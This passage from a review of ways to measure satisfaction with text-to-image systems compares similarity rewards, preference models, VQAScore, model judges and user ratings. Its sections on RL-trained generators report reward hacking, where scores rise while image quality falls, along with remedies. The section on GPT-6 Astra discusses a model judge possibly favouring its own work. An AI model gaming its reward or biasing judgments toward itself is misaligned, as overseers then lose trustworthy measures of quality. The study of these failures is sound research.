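If three images score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Three images that score 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702 get the same advantages. People might see no difference between the second three, in which case the differences in score are probably errors. Training would still respond to them as strongly as to real differences.

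### Generators trained on similarity

In *DivRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in subject-driven generation. They used GRPO to train the image model Flux-Kontext on a similarity reward. The reward matches small regions of the output to regions of the reference image and counts how many look alike. Matching regions don't have to be in the same place, which should leave the model free to change the subject's pose.

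| Training reward | DINO similarity to the reference | Overlap of the subject's outline | Structural difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.433 |
| Similarity alone | 0.670 | 0.757 | 0.383 |
| Structural difference alone | 0.520 | 0.634 | 0.489 |
| Structural difference, with a minimum similarity | 0.600 | 0.694 | 0.453 |

Training on similarity alone raised DINO similarity from 0.594 to 0.670, but the outputs also copied more of the reference's structure. DINO was not the reward, but part of its rise may have come from copied poses, so a gain on a second score is not necessarily independent confirmation of better results.

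The remedy in the last row treats similarity as a minimum requirement instead of a goal. In the first stage, the model learns to produce different structures, with no reward for similarity. In the second stage, an image with similarity $v$ below 0.5 has its reward reduced by $5(0.5-v)^2$. This penalty is 0.05 at a similarity of 0.4 and 0.45 at 0.2. Above 0.5, copying the reference more closely does not increase the reward.

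The resulting model was slightly better than the original on both similarity and structural difference, but the overlap between outlines did not change. Rewarding structural difference alone caused a different problem, because a model can earn that reward by drawing something unrelated to the subject.

A similar problem appears in video. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) uses the similarity of face embeddings as a reward, to keep a person recognisable when a photograph is turned into a video. The full method has two safeguards, including a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without the safeguards, facial similarity was higher, but the faces became rigid and stayed too close to the photograph. A user who wanted a video of a friend laughing would presumably prefer the version with the lower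 score.

### Generators trained on predicted preferences

Preference models have the same weakness when used as rewards. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), Mao, Chen and colleagues had people compare Stable Diffusion 3 with a version trained using the preference model PickScore as the reward. People found the trained version more attractive, but its image quality was lower. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" only for cases like this, in which the reward rises while people judge the images to be worse.

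In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) traced such failures to particular rewards. When they trained the image model Janus-Pro on HPS, another preference model, its images drifted towards vivid, oversaturated colours. Training on an object detector produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. With every reward they tried, the model also made structural errors, such as duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

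The rewards had done little to discourage these errors. In 202 pairs of images, each with one visibly flawed image and one flawless one, HPS scored the flawless image higher in only 53% of pairs, and a predictor of aesthetic appeal in 42%. Hong and colleagues therefore built an extra reward, ArtifactReward, by refining the instructions to a vision-language model that checks images for flaws. It favoured the flawless image in 80% of pairs.

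The table shows how training affected the larger version of Janus-Pro, as judged by GPT-4o. Consistency means agreement with what the prompt calls for.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
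| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS alone made the images prettier and less realistic. Adding the object detector helped on all three measures, but the researchers still saw distorted objects. ArtifactReward improved realism much more but somewhat reduced aesthetic quality.

The smaller version of Janus-Pro complicates this account, because HPS training raised its realism score, as rated by GPT-4o, from 0.355 to 0.452. An imperfect reward can still greatly improve a weak model, just as choosing from ten images helped in the example with the glitch.

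Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, though *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that this does not address the causes of the problem. Early stopping also requires another measure, ideally human ratings, to show when to stop. According to Mao and colleagues, a KL penalty reduces reward hacking but limits how much the model can improve.

Mao and colleagues instead keep correcting the reward during training. They collect high-quality reference images for each prompt and compare the average reward of these images with the average for the generator's images. If the generator's average is higher, the generator may be exploiting the reward, so they retrain the preference model to score the reference images above the generated ones. People preferred the resulting images to those from ordinary PickScore training in 70.0% of comparisons, although the paper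 reports this figure for image quality in one place and for aesthetics in another.

For a model trained to render text correctly, they used image similarity as the safeguard. The reward for correct lettering had made the pictures less attractive, so they combined it with CLIP similarity to a reference image:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{text}}+(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{CLIP}}(x_r,x),$$

where $x_r$ is the reference image, $x$ is the output, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. People preferred the appearance of these images in 85.3% of comparisons with images from a model trained on the lettering reward alone. Another image model, Qwen-Image, made the reference images, so the generator may have learned Qwen-Image's style as well as better composition. The raters evidently liked the result, but a user who wanted a different style would have no say in the choice of reference.

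## Other ways to estimate satisfaction, and how they compare

Few people who use a text-to-image system have a target image, but all of them write a prompt, and many leave a record of the pictures they chose. Researchers can estimate satisfaction without a target image by using these prompts and choices, or by asking people what they think of the results. Each of these methods requires something that a similarity score doesn't.

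### Scores that compare the image with the prompt

CLIPScore is the rescaled cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the output. Comparing a prompt with an image is closer to what CLIP was trained to do than comparing two images. But *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* describes CLIP as treating text like a "bag of words", so a picture of a dog chasing a cat may score nearly as well for "a cat chasing a dog".

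VQAScore replaces the cosine with a question to a vision-language model. A program inserts the prompt into the question "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." and takes the probability that the model assigns to "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(p,x)=P(\text{Yes}\mid x,\ \text{question containing } p).$$

The model processes the image and the question together, so it can check how the things in the image relate. The score's accuracy is limited by how well the model answers such questions.

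Li, Lin and colleagues collected 1,600 prompts from professional designers, many of which involve counting, comparison or negation. Three annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well images from six systems, including DALL-E 3, matched the prompts. The ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with VQAScore and 0.19 with CLIPScore. Generating three to nine images from each prompt and keeping the one with the highest VQAScore raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Choosing by CLIPScore instead left the average unchanged or lowered it.

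These ratings measure how well an image matches the prompt, so they miss anything the prompt leaves out. For example, the customer who wanted a white blazer didn't mention the collar. A longer prompt would help only if the user knew which details to add.

### Pictures of mental distress

Prompt-based scores can also be unrelated to how useful a picture is to the person who asked for it. He and Qian (2025), in *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, interviewed 20 Chinese students at British universities about their experiences of distress and selected five descriptions from each interview. GPT-4o expanded each description into four detailed prompts, one with basic instructions and the others in the roles of an illustrator, a photographer and a creative artist, and then generated a picture from each prompt. Each student rated the 20 pictures based on their own descriptions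 (400 in all) from 0 to 6 for how much they would help the student express those feelings to others.

Students rated the illustrator's pictures the most helpful, at 2.84 on average, and the photographer's the least, at 2.10. The pictures from the basic instructions did best on an automatic score based on BLIP-2, another image-text network. Across all the pictures, the rank correlation between this score and the students' ratings was only 0.03. The students' comments suggest that they cared most about whether a picture captured their emotional state.

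The program compared each picture with GPT-4o's expanded prompt rather than the student's own words. If the expanded prompt misrepresented what the student had described, a picture that matched it would score high but be useless to the student. The study therefore provides little evidence about users who write the whole prompt themselves. It is more relevant to systems that rewrite prompts internally, as GPT-Image-1 does, if evaluators score the images against the rewritten version.

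The students' own ratings were the only direct evidence of whether the pictures helped. Image similarity could not have replaced them, because there was no picture of each student's feelings to compare the generated ones with.

### Preference models

Preference models, which score an image for a given prompt, need many human votes for training. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) lists several training sets, from 137,000 preference samples for ImageReward to 1.5 million image pairs for HPSv3. PickScore and HPSv2 are adapted versions of CLIP, while HPSv3 builds on a vision-language model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a newer model trained on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 systems.

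The usual training loss, which *BaseReward* (2025) gives for reward models in general, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x_w$ is the image that the person chose, $x_l$ is the rejected one, and $r$ is the model's score. If the chosen image scores 1 point higher, the model is predicting that 73% of people would choose it, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of chosen images relative to rejected ones.

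The difference between two scores therefore predicts how a vote would go, unlike the difference between two cosines. But this holds only for images made from the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every lighthouse picture would leave the loss unchanged, because the 5 cancels in every comparison. The votes therefore can't show whether a lighthouse picture that scores 2 satisfies its user more than a market picture that scores 1. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that researchers nevertheless use these models to score images one at a time.

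Training also treats every win alike, even if both pictures were useless to the voter.

### How accurately preference models predict choices

Average scores from preference models can rank systems well. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* compares several scores with people's preferences among image models. The squared correlations were 0.83 for HPSv2, 0.81 for ImageReward and 0.12 for CLIPScore, which correspond to correlations of about 0.91, 0.90 and 0.35. These figures come from only four models, the newest from 2023. On nine models, including newer ones such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, the squared correlations were 0.69 for ImageReward, 0.48 for HPSv2 and 0.00 for CLIPScore.

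Predicting which of two particular images a person will choose is harder. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested preference models and general-purpose language models on two sets of human choices, GenAI-Bench from 2024 and MMRB2 from 2025. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Agreement on GenAI-Bench | Agreement on MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 68.8% | 55.0% |
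| PickScore | 70.0% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| RubricRM (larger version) | 74.1% | 72.0% |

The three older preference models do 11 to 14 points worse on the newer set, probably because they learned from images unlike those that current systems make. Harder comparisons in the newer set are a less likely reason, since Gemini 3.1 Pro does equally well on both. Retraining can help, and *HPSv3++* (2026) presents a successor to HPSv3, trained with images from a newer system, that reaches 76.3% on GenAI-Bench.

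Unlike the other preference models, RubricRM first writes a list of weighted criteria for the prompt, such as correct lettering. It then scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion and compares the weighted totals, which makes it easier to see why an image won. But RubricRM infers the weights from the prompt, so it can't detect that this user cares most about the name on the boat.

Preference models also give conflicting scores. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tests methods for selecting promising images before a system has finished generating them. With the most successful method, HPSv3 scored the selected image above the ordinary output for 61% of prompts, but HPSv3 and ImageReward both did so for only 29%. In one example, the method correctly produced four dogs from a prompt for four. HPSv2 and HPSv3 gave that image their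 highest scores, while ImageReward gave it its lowest. A higher score from one preference model is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the image.

### Do preference models underrate detailed images?

In 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argued that models built on CLIP and similar networks penalise rich detail. They approximate CLIPScore as

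$$\frac{I(x;p)}{\sqrt{I(p)\,I(x)}},$$

where $I(p)$ and $I(x)$ are the amounts of information in the prompt and the image, and $I(x;p)$ is the amount they share. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and both of two images express all 4. A plain image with nothing else scores $4/\sqrt{4\times4}=1$, while one with 12 further units of texture, light and background scores $4/\sqrt{4\times16}=0.5$. This is a rough model of CLIP, not a derivation, but it explains why a picture could lose points for details the prompt doesn't mention.

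To test the idea, the researchers had a language model add detail to prompts, then used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to generate images from both the original and detailed versions. Images from the detailed prompts scored lower on average on CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore. The drop was noticeable for CLIP (0.340 to 0.326) and ImageReward (0.955 to 0.914), but tiny for PickScore (22.03 to 22.01).

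Ba and colleagues also paired 360,000 detailed pictures with existing ones that people had preferred to an alternative. Nobody voted on these pairs. The researchers assumed that the detailed picture was better, and counted a score as correct if it favoured that picture. CLIP did so 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0% and PickScore 75.4%. On pairs that people had judged, PickScore was right 74.8% of the time, so it did no worse with detailed pictures. A score that the researchers trained on their assumption favoured the detailed picture every time, but it agreed with people's votes only 64.7% of the time, less often than PickScore did.

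Better evidence comes from a small study in which ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred a generator trained with the researchers' combined score to one trained with PickScore in 71.4% of comparisons. People seem to like the richer pictures. But a penalty for unrequested details may be appropriate when someone has a target image, because GPT-4's additions to prompts made it harder for people to copy a picture.

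### Models of one person's taste

A general preference model gives everyone the same answer. PIGReward, from Lee and colleagues, tries to predict an individual's choices from a few earlier ones, without retraining for each user:

1. A vision-language model examines each earlier choice, including the picture the user rejected, and writes an explanation of why the user might have made it.
2. Another vision-language model receives these explanations, along with a new prompt and two new pictures, and lists criteria that seem to matter to this user.
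3. It scores both pictures on each criterion, adds up the scores and predicts that the user will choose the picture with the higher total.

Plausible explanations are easy to write for either choice, so the researchers had the explaining model explain both the choice a person had made and the opposite one, then trained it to favour explanations of the real choice. GPT-4o wrote several thousand worked examples for the scoring model, and the researchers discarded those that reached the wrong answer.

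PIGReward predicted 84.9% of choices on PIGBench, its developers' own test, compared with 67.9% for the best model without access to the user's history. The published percentages suggest only about 106 test comparisons, which would put the 95% interval for PIGReward's score at roughly 78% to 92%. PIGBench is also designed to focus on cases where tastes differ. On Pick-a-Pic, an older dataset designed to capture general preferences, PIGReward reached 63.8%, compared with 59.9% for the best model without the history. Knowing the user probably helps most when a prompt is vague enough for people to want quite different images.

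The method needs several past choices per user, and its accuracy rose as that number increased from one to eight. It also needs a record of what the user turned down, which Lee and colleagues note is missing from PIP, a dataset of prompts and images from 1,002 users. Even a complete history shows only the user's general taste, whereas a target image shows what the user currently wants.

### Multimodal language models as judges

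Researchers can also give a general-purpose model the prompt and the images and ask it to pick the better image or score each one. This requires no human votes for training, but researchers still need human judgments to check the model's answers, and the results depend heavily on the model and the question asked.

*What Makes a Good Generated Image* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, AAAI 2026) compared models from 2024 with more than 40 human raters, all AI researchers, who judged pairs of images overall and on six attributes, such as style and anatomy. GPT-4o's overall judgments had a correlation of 0.46 with the raters'. PickScore, a much smaller model, did slightly better, at 0.50.

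The models did worst on anatomy. Parthasarathy and colleagues posed a 3D human figure with its joints within or outside their normal range, and asked whether the figure was anatomically correct. A human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time, GPT-4o 51.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%. Guessing would give 50%. The models tended to call athletic poses, such as kicking a ball, impossible. When the researchers asked them to estimate the joint angles first, their estimates were reasonable, but their answers were no more accurate.

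Current models are much better judges overall. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had ten raters with art backgrounds rank 12 pieces of pixel art for each of 100 tasks, and had GPT-6 Astra mark each piece out of 100. They compared each rater's ranking with the average ranking of the other nine using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The raters scored from 0.465 to 0.649, averaging 0.578, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.554. Ignoring ties, this means GPT-6 Astra put about 78% of pairs in the same order as the group, compared with 79% for the average rater.

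GPT-6 Astra also made one of the 12 pieces for each task, and it gave its own work the highest average mark. Nine of the ten raters ranked its work first too, so favouritism can't explain its first place, though it could have widened its lead. The raters were judging pixel art for a benchmark, not pictures they had wanted for themselves. The study didn't repeat the test with the posed figures, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra can recognise an anatomically impossible elbow.

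How researchers ask a model to judge images also matters. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL agreed with people on 49.1% of image pairs when it scored each image separately and 60.5% when it compared the two directly. Direct comparison also gave more consistent answers over five runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 instead of 0.73. *PixelBench* got good results from separate scores, but with a far stronger model, written criteria for each type of subject and an example picture. Researchers who can't afford such a model should probably have a weaker one compare pairs.

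Model judges agree with people much more often on specific questions than on overall verdicts. In *KnowVis*, the main model judge matches human answers to about 98% of checklist questions, and the alternative judges match 91% to 92%. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports up to 93% agreement on yes-or-no questions that a language model derived from users' prompts. But a checklist can only cover what someone thought to include, so it shares the main weakness of VQAScore.

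### Asking users and watching what they do

A rating from the person who wanted the picture is the most direct measure of satisfaction available. It reflects wishes that the prompt left out and how much each flaw matters to that person. But people use rating scales differently, their ratings may depend on how many failed attempts came before, and nobody else can repeat the measurement. Researchers also have to reach users while they still remember what they wanted, which is why He and Qian showed the students the context of each description along with the pictures.

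Ratings from other people are easier to collect. They work well for questions whose answers anyone can check, such as whether a hand has five fingers or whether the name on a boat reads "Marta". They work less well for satisfaction, because raters have to guess what the user wanted.

Votes in public arenas fall between the two. Visitors choose between pictures from two unnamed systems, and can be judging results of their own prompts. Their votes can therefore reflect wishes that the prompts don't mention. But people may vote carelessly, so the team that trained a model on 5 million votes filtered out careless voters first.

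A company can instead record whether users download a picture, edit it or generate another. This costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt anyone, but the meaning of each action is uncertain. Suppose that 60% of pictures satisfy their users. Satisfied users generate another picture 30% of the time out of curiosity, while dissatisfied users do so 70% of the time and otherwise give up. Then users make another attempt after 46% of all pictures, made up of 18% that satisfied them and 28% that didn't. If the company counted every new attempt as a rejection, about 39% of the pictures it counted as rejected would have satisfied their users.

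These invented rates would also vary between systems. People may try again more often with a fast, free system than with a slow, expensive one, even if the pictures are equally good. A company could ask a random sample of users how satisfied they were and use the answers to estimate how satisfied users usually are when they take each action on its system.

### Matching the measure to the question

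Image similarity is most useful when an existing picture shows what the user wants more completely than the prompt does. Editing is a common case. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) found that a model judge and human annotators agreed only 66.5% of the time on whether an image output was correct. Many of the disagreements it examined, across images and video, involved edits that had strayed from the original. Directly comparing the areas meant to stay unchanged with the original would detect such changes with little compute.

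| Question | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How closely can people reproduce a given picture with this system? | Image similarity, checked against human ratings | A target image |
| Which of many attempts come closest to a design the client has approved? | Image similarity to make a shortlist, then the client's choice | The approved design |
| Did an edit leave the rest of the photograph alone? | PSNR or LPIPS outside the edited area, with a separate check of the edit | The original photograph and the boundaries of the edit |
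| Is this picture nearly a copy of an existing one? | A perceptual hash, or a score designed to detect copies | The existing picture |
| Does the picture show what the prompt asks for? | VQAScore, or a checklist answered by a model judge | The prompt and a strong vision-language model |
| Which system do people generally prefer? | Votes, or a model judge comparing pairs | Voters, or recent votes to check the judge against |
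| Which picture will appeal to this regular user? | A personalised preference model | Past choices, including rejected pictures |
| Are the bodies and hands well drawn? | Human inspection, or a model judge tested on such flaws | Inspectors, or examples with known flaws |
| Did users without a target image get what they wanted? | The users' own ratings | Access to the users soon after they finish |
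| Is satisfaction with a service changing over time? | Records of behaviour, combined with regular surveys | Usage data and a random sample of users |
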